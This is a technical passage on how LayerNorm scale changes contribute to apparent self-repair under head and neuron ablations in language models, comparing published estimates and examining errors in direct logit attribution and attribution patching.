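The same head loses the same direct effect in every row, but the measured loss is about three times as large under resample ablation as under zero ablation.

Not all actual heads behave this way. Zero-ablating head L11H0 of Pythia-160M reduced the norm of the residual stream by around 5%, which Rushing and Nanda found without selecting tokens by direct effect. Zero-ablating head L11H3 of GPT-2 Small changed the scale even more. But for another last-layer head of GPT-2 Small, all the ablations changed the scale by similar amounts. In GPT-2, an MLP layer follows the last attention layer, so the final scale can also include the MLP layer's response to the ablation.

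If zero-ablating a head lowers the scale by 5%, a correct logit of 10 rises whenever the head's direct effect is below 0.5. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they ablated a last-layer head of Pythia-160M that had been contributing positively to the correct logit. They call it L11H10 in the text and L11H0 in the figure's caption. Someone who saw only the logits would wrongly conclude that the head had been lowering the correct one.

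Wang and colleagues had already rejected zero ablation because later components might rely on a head's average output as a constant, and because replacing that output with zero had given noisy results. According to Rushing and Nanda's measurements, the average output also contributes to the length of the stream, so setting it to zero can disturb the scale even if no later component uses it.

Most scale ratios are close to 1, but even a small change in scale can offset a noticeable share of a direct effect. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a difference of 10 logits. That gain is a fifth of a direct effect of 1 and a twentieth of a direct effect of 4, a size that Rushing and Nanda rarely saw. When the correct logit is 10, the scale has to fall by only about 3% to offset 30% of a direct effect of 1.

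### Where the 30% figure comes from

To estimate normalization's share in more than the last layer, Rushing and Nanda split the self-repair of each head into three parts:

$$\text{self-repair}=\sum_{\text{later heads}}\Delta\text{DE}_h+\sum_{\text{later MLPs}}\Delta\text{DE}_m+\text{normalization's part}$$

The self-repair attributed to normalization is the measured total self-repair minus the measured changes in the later heads and later MLP layers.

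A remainder can easily collect errors from the other terms, but this one has an exact meaning. Rushing and Nanda calculate all direct effects with the ordinary scale. If $r'$ is the final stream after the ablation, including the changed outputs of later layers, then the remainder is

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\frac{w\cdot r'}{S}$$

This is the effect of the new final scale on the logit the model would otherwise have produced. It generalizes the last-layer formula to a head in any layer.

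The remainder depends on how later layers respond to the ablation as well as on the missing head, because both affect the new scale $S'$. If a later MLP layer writes a longer vector after the ablation, the stream grows and normalization's part shrinks, although the MLP layer caused the change. The remainder excludes the effects of internal normalization. When a recalculated scale at the input of a later head changes that head's output, the calculation attributes the change to the head. The 30% figure therefore covers only the final normalization. These complications don't arise for last-layer heads in Pythia, since no later head or MLP layer can respond.

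For each selected token, Rushing and Nanda divided normalization's part by the head's direct effect in the ordinary run. They clipped the results to between 0% and 100%, then averaged them. In most models, the average was around 30% for many layers, though heads within a layer differed greatly.

Both the selection of tokens and the clipping have important effects on this number, as Rushing and Nanda acknowledge. Its denominator is the direct effect, which is close to zero on most tokens. If rescaling adds 0.2 to the logit, that is 20% of a direct effect of 1 but 2,000% of a direct effect of 0.01. When Rushing and Nanda averaged over all tokens without clipping, a few huge percentages like the second dominated the average and made the results unusable.

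Clipping also allows very different situations to produce the same average:

| Normalization's part as a share of the direct effect | Average without clipping | Average with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every token | 30% | 30% |
| 200% on three tokens in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 30% |
| +60% on half the tokens, −60% on the other half | 0% | 30% |

These patterns are invented, but Rushing and Nanda raise a possibility close to the second one. In their appendix, they note that the result could partly mean that normalization's repair exceeds the whole direct effect in 30% of cases, and they report that it does so on many tokens. Under such a pattern, a researcher who predicted the loss from ablation by subtracting 30% from every head's direct effect could be wrong on almost every token.

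In the last pattern, normalization would do nothing on average and clipping alone would create the 30%, which would be worse for Rushing and Nanda's conclusion. The scale ratios make this unlikely for L11H2, since normalization rarely worked in the opposite direction on its top tokens. For other heads, the average alone cannot rule it out. Rushing and Nanda advise readers to treat the 30% as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

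### A share of the direct effect or of the self-repair?

The wording of the result varies within the paper and between its versions. In the abstract, Rushing and Nanda write that normalization can repair up to 30% of the *direct effect*. This matches the calculation, except that "up to" suggests a maximum and the calculation gives an average. In the discussion, they write that normalization explains up to around 30% of the *self-repair* on average, which is a fraction of a different quantity.

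Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.4, so the self-repair is 0.6. If normalization supplies 0.3, it repairs 30% of the direct effect and accounts for half of the self-repair. If it instead accounts for 30% of the self-repair, it supplies only 0.18. The two percentages differ most in the last layer of Pythia, where normalization accounts for all of the self-repair even if it repairs only a small part of the direct effect.

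Rushing and Nanda calculated the final normalization's self-repair as a share of the direct effect. Their result does not imply that heads and MLP layers produce the other 70% of self-repair, because part of a direct effect usually goes unrepaired. Dividing averages would not convert their figure into a share of self-repair, because the clipping acts on each token separately and the parts of the self-repair can have opposite signs.

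The introduction also changed. Rushing and Nanda attributed "up to 30%" of the self-repair of direct effects to the normalization scale in the first version, and "possibly 30%" in the final version, for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The abstract of a workshop version, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Model*, gives no number and states only that the final scale can contribute to self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly attributes self-repair partly to LayerNorm and partly to a small set of neurons. This summary is safer than the percentage because it holds under either definition of the share.

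### A side effect of the intervention

When Rushing and Nanda first observed self-repair, they assumed that models had learned it. Their results led them to see the part that comes from normalization as a side effect of the model's mathematics and of how an ablation changes the length of the residual stream.

Evidence from the last layer of Pythia supports this view. The final normalization divides by the length of whatever vector it receives, so it also reduces the surviving contributions if an ablation makes the stream longer. No later component responds to the loss or replaces the missing information, and the self-repair can be explained without dropout or any other pressure towards robustness.

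Training still has some influence on the result, because the scale falls when a component is removed if its output agrees with the others, and the model learned those outputs. But the outputs can agree simply because several components help to predict the same token, without any of them serving as a backup for the others.

Rushing and Nanda do not extend this conclusion to all self-repair. For the part that comes from later heads, they discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an earlier head is missing, the signal that normally activates it remains in the stream, and a later head can respond to that signal. They call the idea speculative and mention evidence against it, such as basic heads that copy information from the previous token and seem to have no backup.

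Normalization may have affected one of their experiments for this hypothesis. They multiplied the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium by three and added the result to the stream that the head reads. The head's direct effect fell, as it might if the head responds to signs that its task is already done. But a large addition can also increase the stream's norm, and the internal normalization then shrinks everything else the head reads. Separating these explanations would require repeating the test with the scale at the head's input frozen.

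Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping the model close to its ordinary internal states. Researchers can avoid zero ablation, freeze the normalization scales while they ablate, or use path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen routes through the network. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large measurement error would seldom change which ones a researcher selects. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified, particularly if self-repair is much stronger for some than for others.

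## Later estimates of normalization's share in self-repair

Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30% is normalization's repair as a share of the missing head's direct effect. It doesn't measure how normalization compares with the other sources of self-repair, in which later components change what they write. Researchers have described three of these other sources.

When earlier components promote a word in the text as the next token, some attention heads attend to that word and lower its logit, a behavior that McDougall and colleagues called copy suppression in 2023. If a researcher removes the head that promoted the token, the suppression weakens too. Suppose one head adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressing head subtracts 0.3 in response. Removing the first head can also remove the suppression, so the logit falls by only 0.7, even though no other head has begun to promote "Mary" instead.

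MLP neurons can also compensate for a missing head. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's contribution and cancel less of it once the head is removed. They call this anti-erasure. On over 40% of the tokens they examined, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer restored 10% of the missing head's direct effect. But the important neurons change from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and these changes partly cancelled out.

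Backup heads contribute more when another head is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this for the name movers of GPT-2 Small, the heads that copy the correct name to the output. In the ordinary run, the three name movers contributed 2.52 logits to the difference between the two names, and their eight backups contributed 0.57. With the name movers removed, the backups contributed 1.68, and the difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The contribution of the other 133 heads changed by about as much as that of the backups, from −0.77 to +0.39. They include a head known to oppose the correct name, so weaker suppression may explain part of the change. The paper calculates these contributions using each run's own final normalization scale, so normalization may also have affected them slightly.

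### Separating the sources on one task

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured these sources alongside normalization in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They asked why compression can harm large language models more than small ones, and whether self-repair hides the damage. They used the same two-name task, and their score was the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one.

They ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit, and split the result as follows:

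$$\text{harm}=\text{deficit}-\text{release}-\text{backup}-\text{normalization}$$

The *harm* is how much the difference between the two names' logits falls. The *deficit* is the sum of the fixed-scale direct effects that the ablation removes. *Release* is the reduction in copy suppression, and *backup* is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, including neurons that erase less. The normalization term is the remainder that Rushing and Nanda calculated, applied here to a difference between two logits.

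In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the ten strongest retrieval heads. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits, of which release supplied 0.32 and backup 0.51. That leaves about 0.14 for normalization, or 14% of the repair. As they removed more heads, backup grew to at least twice as large as release, while the normalization term never exceeded 0.21 logits. Beyond about 140 heads, the normalization term became slightly negative, which means normalization added to the harm.

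The change of sign is easier to explain if the normalization term is written as $m'(1-S'/S)$, where $m'$ is the difference between the names after the ablation. The average difference stayed positive even in the largest ablations, so a negative term suggests that the scale had risen. Removing many heads can lengthen the stream if those heads had been cancelling part of it, or if later layers write longer vectors in response.

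### Normalization's share across model sizes

Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis in six Pythia models. They chose ablations that removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect in each model, scaling down the last head instead of removing it where necessary, and then tested them on 2,000 new prompts. The last two columns are calculated from their results:

| Pythia model | Deficit | Release | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Normalization as share of deficit | Normalization as share of repair |
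|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 15% | 14% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | 6% | 4% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | 4% | 4% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 7% | 16% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 6% | 18% |

Normalization contributed to self-repair in every model, but at least one other source always contributed more. Normalization's contribution did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The large models repaired less mainly because the suppressing heads and the other attention heads restored less. This makes normalization's share of the repair look large at 12B, even though it supplied only 0.049 logits.

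The changes in scale behind these numbers are small. Dividing the average logit difference between the names by the value it would have had at the old scale gives a scale ratio of about 1.03 for the 410M model and 1.01 for the 12B model. These ratios are estimated from averages because the ordinary logit differences come from a separate set of prompts with the same templates.

Gupta and colleagues also prevented the suppressing heads and the main backup heads from changing their outputs, and let the rest of the model respond. In Pythia-410M, the harm rose to 0.73 logits, close to the full deficit of 0.80, so normalization and the remaining components together restored only about 0.07. In Pythia-12B, the harm reached 1.02 logits, more than the deficit, so other responses to the ablation more than cancelled anything normalization restored.

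### Compensation as a constant opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests whether compensating components switch on after an ablation or were already opposing the ablated signal beforehand. To distinguish the two, the researchers needed an intervention whose strength they could vary. They asked instruction-tuned models from four families whether statements were true, pairing each statement with one that had the opposite truth value and differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

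If a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its twin, they set it to

$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a+a'}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}(a-a')$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *dose*. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its ordinary value, 0 puts it halfway between the two values, and −1 gives it the twin's value. They then measured the contribution $E$ of a later neuron, or of a similar small unit, at several doses. Between 1 and −1, it lay close to a straight line:

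$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the later unit supports the verdict more as the core's signal gets weaker. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. But the sample included only units that write words about truth and falsity, so the counts don't describe neurons in general.

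Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, which depend on the data. If a core neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its twin, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2. This pushes the neuron past its value for "false", so it does more than remove the signal for "true".

The backup heads in GPT-2 Small also respond gradually. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that reducing the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% lengthened the backups' outputs by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, an almost linear increase. If the backups switched on only after a complete failure, their outputs would not have lengthened until the 100% reduction.

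### Where the 4.5% figure comes from

A change in the final scale could in principle imitate this kind of compensation, since it multiplies every later contribution. The researchers behind *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore calculated how much of the change normalization could explain. If a unit contributes $E_0$ in the ordinary run and only the final scale changes, the change in its contribution is

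$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)E_0$$

The researchers measured a unit's contribution at a given dose by comparing two runs. The core neurons had that dose in both runs, and in one run they also set the later unit to the value it would have on the twin statement with the core at the same dose. Everything else could respond, including every normalization layer, so the scale was not frozen in any run. The researchers recorded the final scale on 50 statement pairs in each of three models and put the ratios into the formula. Unlike the runs, the formula assumes that the unit keeps its ordinary contribution $E_0$.

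They applied it to one neuron per model, for true and false statements and at two doses, which gives 12 cases. In six, the change in scale would have moved the contribution in the direction opposite to the observed change. In the other six, it explained at most 4.5% of the observed change.

The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that contributed −2.86 to the verdict on true statements in the ordinary run. At the strongest dose, which moved the core four times as far as a full swap with the twin, it contributed +4.08. The stream had become longer, with a scale ratio of 0.89. That ratio alone would have changed the neuron's contribution from −2.86 to about −2.55, which is 4.5% of the total change of 6.94. The change of sign is the best evidence against normalization as the main cause, because multiplying a negative contribution by a positive ratio can't make it positive.

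The limit of 4.5% depends on applying the ratio to the contribution from the ordinary run. Rushing and Nanda, as well as Gupta and colleagues, apply it to what remains after the intervention, which can give a larger share. For example, a Llama neuron's contribution rose from −0.04 to +0.17 while the scale ratio was 1.157. At the old scale, the final contribution would have been about 0.15, so rescaling supplied about 0.02 of the 0.21 change, or roughly a tenth. The neuron still changed sign, so the main conclusion holds, but 4.5% is an upper limit only under the first method.

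The test also provides little evidence about ordinary ablation. Swapping an activation for its twin's value doesn't remove a vector from the stream, and a dose below −1 writes a larger change than any natural input would. Neither intervention necessarily reduces the stream's norm. The researchers say their result doesn't apply to deletions, for which they would still freeze the scale.

### Why the percentages differ

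The figures of 30%, 14% and 4.5% are not competing measurements of one quantity:

| Source | Intervention | Score | Normalization's part is divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda, several models | Resample one head | Correct token's logit, on the head's top 2% of tokens | The head's direct effect | About 30% |
| Gupta and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Zero ten heads | Difference between two names | All self-repair | About 14% |
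| Gupta and colleagues, Pythia | Zero heads worth about 0.8 logits | Difference between two names | The heads' direct effects | 1% to 15% |
| *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, three models | Shift one or two neurons | Difference between true and false answers | Change in one later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |

The Pythia results and the 30% have the most similar denominators, but the Pythia results measure the difference between two names' logits, while the 30% is based on the correct token's logit. The difference between the names was ordinarily only about 4 to 5 logits, so a scale ratio of 1.02 would add less than 0.1 to it. The same ratio would add 0.2 to a correct token's logit of 10. Normalization can therefore appear half as important on the two-name task even when the scale changes by the same amount.

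The averaging also differs, since Rushing and Nanda averaged the clipped percentages of single tokens, whereas the Pythia shares above divide one average by another. Suppose normalization adds 0.2 on each of two tokens, where the missing head had direct effects of 0.2 and 2. The repaired percentages are 100% and 10%, which average 55%, but the total repair of 0.4 is only 18% of the total direct effect of 2.2. Averaging percentages gives more weight to tokens on which the head contributes little, even within the selected top 2%.

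Other differences are harder to correct for. Choosing tokens with large direct effects increases the denominator, but it also favours tokens on which removing the head lowers the scale more. Zero ablation often changes the scale more than resampling does. The change in scale from removing ten heads at once isn't the sum of the changes from removing each one, because the length of the stream also depends on the angles between the heads' outputs. The models also differ, and normalization's share of the deficit varied from 1% to 15% even within the Pythia family.

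For these reasons, the lower figures don't show that the 30% estimate was wrong. The scale ratio, reported with the logit or logit difference it multiplies, would be easier to compare across studies than any of the percentages.

### The part that internal normalization plays

Like the 30% figure, the later estimates cover only the final normalization. When a changed scale at a component's input alters how much it writes, Gupta and colleagues count the change as release if a suppressing head writes less, and as backup if another head or an MLP layer writes more. The full effect of normalization could be larger or smaller than their normalization term, since internal rescaling can help or harm the correct answer.

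In one of their experiments, they removed the retrieval heads' outputs only from the inputs of selected backup heads. The backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly, whereas removing the retrieval heads completely made the backup heads contribute more. If the normalization at those inputs adjusted to this change, then the change alone was not enough to activate the backup heads. Changes elsewhere in the model must have contributed, and these could include rescaling at other layers.

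The closest test of internal normalization is the freezing experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The paper measures a head's importance as the squared change in the model's output when that head is removed, and its growth as the increase in importance after the name movers are removed. Freezing the normalization scales reduced the backup heads' average growth from 0.076 to 0.062, leaving about 81% of it. For all other heads, average growth fell from about zero to −0.030, roughly twice as large a drop. Recalculating the scales therefore raised the measured importance of heads in general, but by less for the backups than for the others.

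But the researchers froze the internal and final scales together, so the missing 19% could come from either, and none of these studies separates the two effects. Repeating the ablation with only the internal scales frozen, and then with only the final scale frozen, would show how much each contributes and whether they interact. The 19% also can't be compared directly with shares of a logit, because growth is a squared measure.

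## Errors from treating the normalization scale as constant

Interpretability researchers usually handle normalization by freezing the scale $S$ at its values from an ordinary run. This is exact for that run, but it becomes an approximation when they remove or replace a component, because the model would then have computed a different $S$.

### What freezing makes possible

Apart from biases, fixed-scale direct effects add up exactly to the logit, but recomputed direct effects don't. Suppose the final stream consists of 100 components of equal length, all at right angles to each other, and the correct token's logit is 10. Removing any one component shortens the stream by about 0.5%, so normalization scales up the remaining components by about 0.5%. The 100 fixed-scale effects add up to 10, but the recomputed effects add up to only about 5. If all the components pointed in the same direction,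 removing any one would leave every logit unchanged, and the recomputed effects would add up to zero.

Direct logit attribution relies on this additivity at the final normalization. Circuit analysis also needs it at the internal normalizations, because tracing how one component feeds another requires a fixed linear map between them. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) lists several studies that froze the scale for this reason, including McDougall et al. (2023) on copy suppression and two studies of *sparse features*. Sparse features are directions that an algorithm picks out of a model's internal values so that only a few are active on any one token.

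The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) treat the normalization scale as constant. Each graph describes a single prompt. The method replaces the MLP layers with sparse features plus error terms, and holds the attention patterns and normalization denominators at the values recorded on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The arrows omit any influence a feature has through the scale, even if its main effect is to lengthen the residual stream and so weaken everything else in it.

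Researchers can also freeze the scale during an ablation, so that later layers respond to the missing component but not to a new divisor. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this in GPT-2 Small while looking for the backup name movers. It scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Freezing the scales raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. Also freezing the mean that LayerNorm subtracts gave 0.978, so nearly all of the gain came from the division.

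All these methods use the scale recorded at each position in the given text. Replacing $S$ with a single average for all texts is a much harsher change. When Heimersheim did this to every normalization layer of GPT-2 Small at once, the model broke and further training could not repair it. Changing the layers gradually while fine-tuning the model worked, and Heimersheim took this as evidence that the common practice of linearizing normalization "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". But a model that can learn to do without normalization may still have used it before. The fine-tuning result also does not show how accurate the frozen-scale numbers are for single components in the original model.

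### Testing direct logit attribution

Baroni and colleagues measured that accuracy. They took every attention head of GPT-2 Small and 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of The Pile, and calculated each head's fixed-scale effect (DLA, for direct logit attribution) and recomputed effect (DE) on the correct next token's logit. They then divided the average gap between the two by the average size of the recomputed effect:

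$$\text{error}=\frac{\frac1N\sum_i\left|\text{DLA}_i-\text{DE}_i\right|}{\frac1N\sum_i\left|\text{DE}_i\right|}\times 100\%$$

The measurement was repeated on two fine-tuned copies of the model. One kept its normalization layers, and the other was trained to use a constant in place of each scale.

| Model | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
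| Fine-tuned with normalization | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned without normalization | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The intervals for the first two models overlap so much that the difference between the models may be noise. But the comparison rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause of the fall to zero.

The 0% discrepancy follows from the definitions. If $S$ is constant, it is the same before and after the subtraction, so both formulas reduce to $w\cdot c/S$. Any model whose last step is linear would score 0%, even with random weights, so replacing only the final normalization would give the same result. The result confirms that the code is correct and that the final normalization was the only source of the discrepancy. Attribution in the normalization-free model may still fail to predict what an ablation will do, because later heads and MLP layers can respond to the missing component.

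For the other two models, the definitions give the gap in a familiar form:

$$\text{DLA}-\text{DE}=\left(\frac{S}{S_{-c}}-1\right)\left(\text{logit}-\text{DLA}\right)$$

This is the self-repair formula for a zero-ablated head in the last block of a Pythia model. The error of direct logit attribution is therefore the same quantity as the repair by the final normalization. Baroni and colleagues measured this quantity for heads in every block by subtracting each head's output directly from the final residual stream.

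Their 49% can also be compared roughly with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, once both have the same denominator. If normalization restores 30% of a fixed-scale effect, the recomputed effect is the remaining 70%, so the gap is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of the recomputed effect. This is close to 49%, but the agreement may be partly luck, because Rushing and Nanda resampled outputs instead of subtracting them, looked only at the tokens where each head mattered most, and clipped their percentages.

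Subtracting a head's whole output is the same as zero ablation at the final stream, so the error would probably be smaller for many heads if it were measured against mean ablation.

The gap also depends on which logit is measured, because it is proportional to the logit that remains. The published formula doesn't subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, although Rushing and Nanda do. Suppose the correct token has a raw logit of −30 and the average is −40. A scale ratio of 1.02 changes the raw logit by −0.6 but its difference from the average by only +0.2. If the 49% comes from raw logits, part of it is a shift common to all tokens, which doesn't affect the model's probabilities. For the same reason, the figure doesn't carry over to the difference between two names' logits, the usual score on the two-name task.

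### What a 49% error means for ranking heads

Researchers often use direct logit attribution only to find the most important heads. An average error of 49% is compatible with a perfect ranking and with a wrong one. Suppose two heads have recomputed effects of 1.00 and 0.90:

| Fixed-scale effect, first head | Fixed-scale effect, second head | Average error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 1.34 | 49% | Correct |
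| 0.55 | 1.38 | 49% | Reversed |

In the first row, attribution overstates the effects of both heads by about the same proportion, so dividing by 1.49 would correct them. Baroni and colleagues found that the error wasn't consistently proportional to the size of the effect, which is why they divided one average by another instead of averaging the ratios. No single factor would therefore correct the fixed-scale effects in GPT-2 Small. The researchers didn't compare the two rankings, so we can't tell from their result how often the order changes.

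The formula for the gap gives an error of at most about 0.3 logits for a head of modest effect, when the logit is 10 and the scale ratios are within about 3% of 1. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of two heads with fixed-scale effects of 0.5 and 0.4, but not of two with effects of 2 and 0.5. It can also reverse the sign of a small effect, so that ablating a head that helps at fixed scale raises the correct logit. Ranking heads by fixed-scale effect is therefore least reliable when their effects are similar, particularly if their cosines with the residual stream differ.

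### Attribution patching

Normalization also seemed likely to make attribution patching inaccurate. This method estimates the effects of many interventions at once by approximating *activation patching*, which uses a clean prompt that the model answers correctly and a corrupted version, for example with the names exchanged. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, replaces one internal vector $a$ with its value from the clean run, and measures how much a score $f$ changes. Each location needs its own run, so testing the stream before each of GPT-2 Small's 12 blocks at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 180 runs.

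Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate:

$$\Delta f\approx\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot\left(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}}\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a f$ describes how the score responds to a tiny change in $a$. One backward pass through the corrupted run gives the gradients for all locations, so the whole calculation needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

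The estimate is accurate only if the score stays close to linear over the full distance between the two vectors. Neel Nanda, who described the method in 2023, called normalization "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for such estimates (quoted by Baroni and colleagues). The normalization layer's derivative ignores changes parallel to the residual stream, so the estimate can be badly wrong when the change is large.

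For example, suppose the layer divides a two-entry vector by its length, and the score is the first entry of the result. If the corrupted stream is (1, 0) and the clean one is (0, 1), patching in the clean stream lowers the score from 1 to 0. The difference between the streams is (−1, 1). Its first entry is parallel to the corrupted stream, so the derivative excludes it and predicts no change in the score.

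Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* recommended Nanda's cautions and jokingly called the problem "reason #78 for why interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm". The remark concerns only attribution patching, though Heimersheim later cited it for direct logit attribution as well.

If normalization were the main obstacle to accurate attribution patching, the method should work better in a model without normalization. Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts for the two-name task, varying the names, places and objects and pairing each prompt with counterparts in the other possible name orders. All prompts had the same number of tokens, with the names in the same positions. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to give poor estimates, and compared the estimates with the results of true activation patching. As their metric, they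 used a normalized difference between the two names' logits.

For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions in the model fine-tuned with normalization and subtracted the total for the normalization-free model. A positive difference would mean that removing normalization reduced the errors. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the errors were slightly larger without normalization, but by less than the usual variation between layers. Results for the original GPT-2 Small were similar to those for the two fine-tuned models. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, keeps both this conclusion and the one on direct logit attribution.

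### What else could cause the errors

Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities. Every block has two candidates, the softmax in attention and the activation function in the MLP layer. The softmax can move a head's attention from one token to another, but a derivative taken while nearly all the weight is on the first token barely reflects that possible shift. Similarly, an MLP neuron that is firmly off in the corrupted run has a gradient close to zero, even if the clean vector would switch it on.

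The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because it compares two trained models rather than one model with and without normalization. Fine-tuning may have removed one source of error and enlarged another. In the ordinary model, normalization limits the size of the vectors that reach the softmax and the neurons. Without it, differences in the residual stream's length reach both directly, which could make their responses more uneven. Baroni and colleagues raise a similar possibility in discussing why their normalization-free models are overconfident.

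Errors can also cancel. If normalization makes the estimates too small and the softmax makes them too large, removing normalization could leave the total error unchanged or increase it.

A more direct test would use only the original model. It would run activation patching and compute the gradients twice, once with the scales recalculated and once with all of them frozen. If the linear estimate matched true patching much better with frozen scales, normalization would be a large source of error in that model after all. Freezing the scales one layer at a time would then show which layers the error comes from.

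The choice of task also limits the conclusion. The two-name task depends heavily on attention heads that select one name over another, so the softmax may matter more there than in tasks that depend on MLP layers. In addition, Baroni and colleagues replaced the whole stream at a position, which is about the largest change patching can make. Replacing a single head's output changes the stream much less, so every kind of nonlinearity should cause less error in a linear estimate. The test therefore gives good reason not to expect that removing normalization will fix attribution patching of whole streams in GPT-2 Small. Whether it would help for single heads, other tasks or larger models is untested.

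### When to freeze the scale

Whether to hold $S$ fixed depends on the question. To explain how components produced a logit in a particular run, a researcher should use fixed-scale effects, because only these add up to the logit. To predict what the model will do without a component, for example before pruning a head to save computation, the researcher should let every scale change, because the pruned model will recompute them.

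Freezing the normalization scale can help in a search for backup components, where the researcher wants to know which components change what they contribute, separately from any change in the divisor. Freezing improved this search in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. But frozen scales can also produce unusual states. If an ablation greatly increases the norm of the residual stream, the next layer receives a larger input than the model's own normalization would ever produce. Running the ablation with both frozen and recalculated scales shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

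### Which replacement to use

Rushing and Nanda's measurements showed that zero ablation usually disturbs the scale most. Whether to use mean or resample ablation is less obvious, because resampling inserts a real output but makes a larger change.

Kousar and Zia (2026) quantify this difference in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. Mean ablation changes the stream by one output's deviation from the average, whereas resampling changes it by the difference between two outputs, which is about $\sqrt2$ times as large. They studied MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which are another way of passing information between positions. In the smallest model, both methods ranked the 12 blocks almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96), but resampling did significantly more damage in seven of them. Either method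 would therefore have worked for ranking the blocks, but a loss in accuracy means little unless the researchers state which replacement they used.

The larger concern in their paper is that an ablation may do damage merely because it disturbs the network, regardless of what the removed component computed. To check, they shuffled the entries of the change that mean ablation makes to the stream and added the shuffled version instead. This *size-matched null* has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, mean-ablating the apparently most important block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled change lowered it by 1.29. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier with attention only, the two effects differed by up to 8.75 points in a single layer, so the control can detect damage that depends on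 content.

Kousar and Zia did not measure normalization scales, and their control does not hold $S$ constant. Shuffling preserves the length of the change but not its dot product with the stream, and the new scale depends on both. For language models, a stricter control would use a random change with the same length and the same dot product with the stream. With LayerNorm, both vectors need their means subtracted first. For a head in the last block of a Pythia model, this control gives exactly the same $S'$ as the real ablation, so any remaining difference in the logits would come from the direction of the removed output. The control needs several random draws because a single draw can give a misleading estimate. For the first block of Swin-T, another attention-only classifier, the estimated content-dependent damage was 1.65 points from a single shuffle and 0.32 points from the average of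 ten.

### Reporting the scale ratio

Kousar and Zia also recommend reporting the rank of the correct answer alongside its log-probability. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number changes the log-probability but not the rank. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one of the last attention blocks raised the average probability of the correct class while lowering accuracy, so the model would have seemed to improve if judged by probability alone. The rank is also useful in language models because a change in the final scale barely affects it.

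The scale ratio is even more useful and takes no extra work to record. Dividing the logit after an ablation by $S/S'$ gives the value it would have had at the old final scale, again apart from the bias. In the earlier example, zero ablation lowered a logit from 10 to 9.70 at a ratio of 1.021. Dividing 9.70 by 1.021 gives 9.50, so the loss at a fixed scale was 0.50. Readers can calculate this from the published logits and ratio without running the model. The correction has to use each token's own ratio, because the average of the corrected logits generally differs from the average logit divided by the average ratio.

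No similar correction works for the internal normalizations, because their effects pass through attention and MLP layers before reaching the logits. To separate those effects, a researcher has to repeat the ablation with the internal scales frozen.

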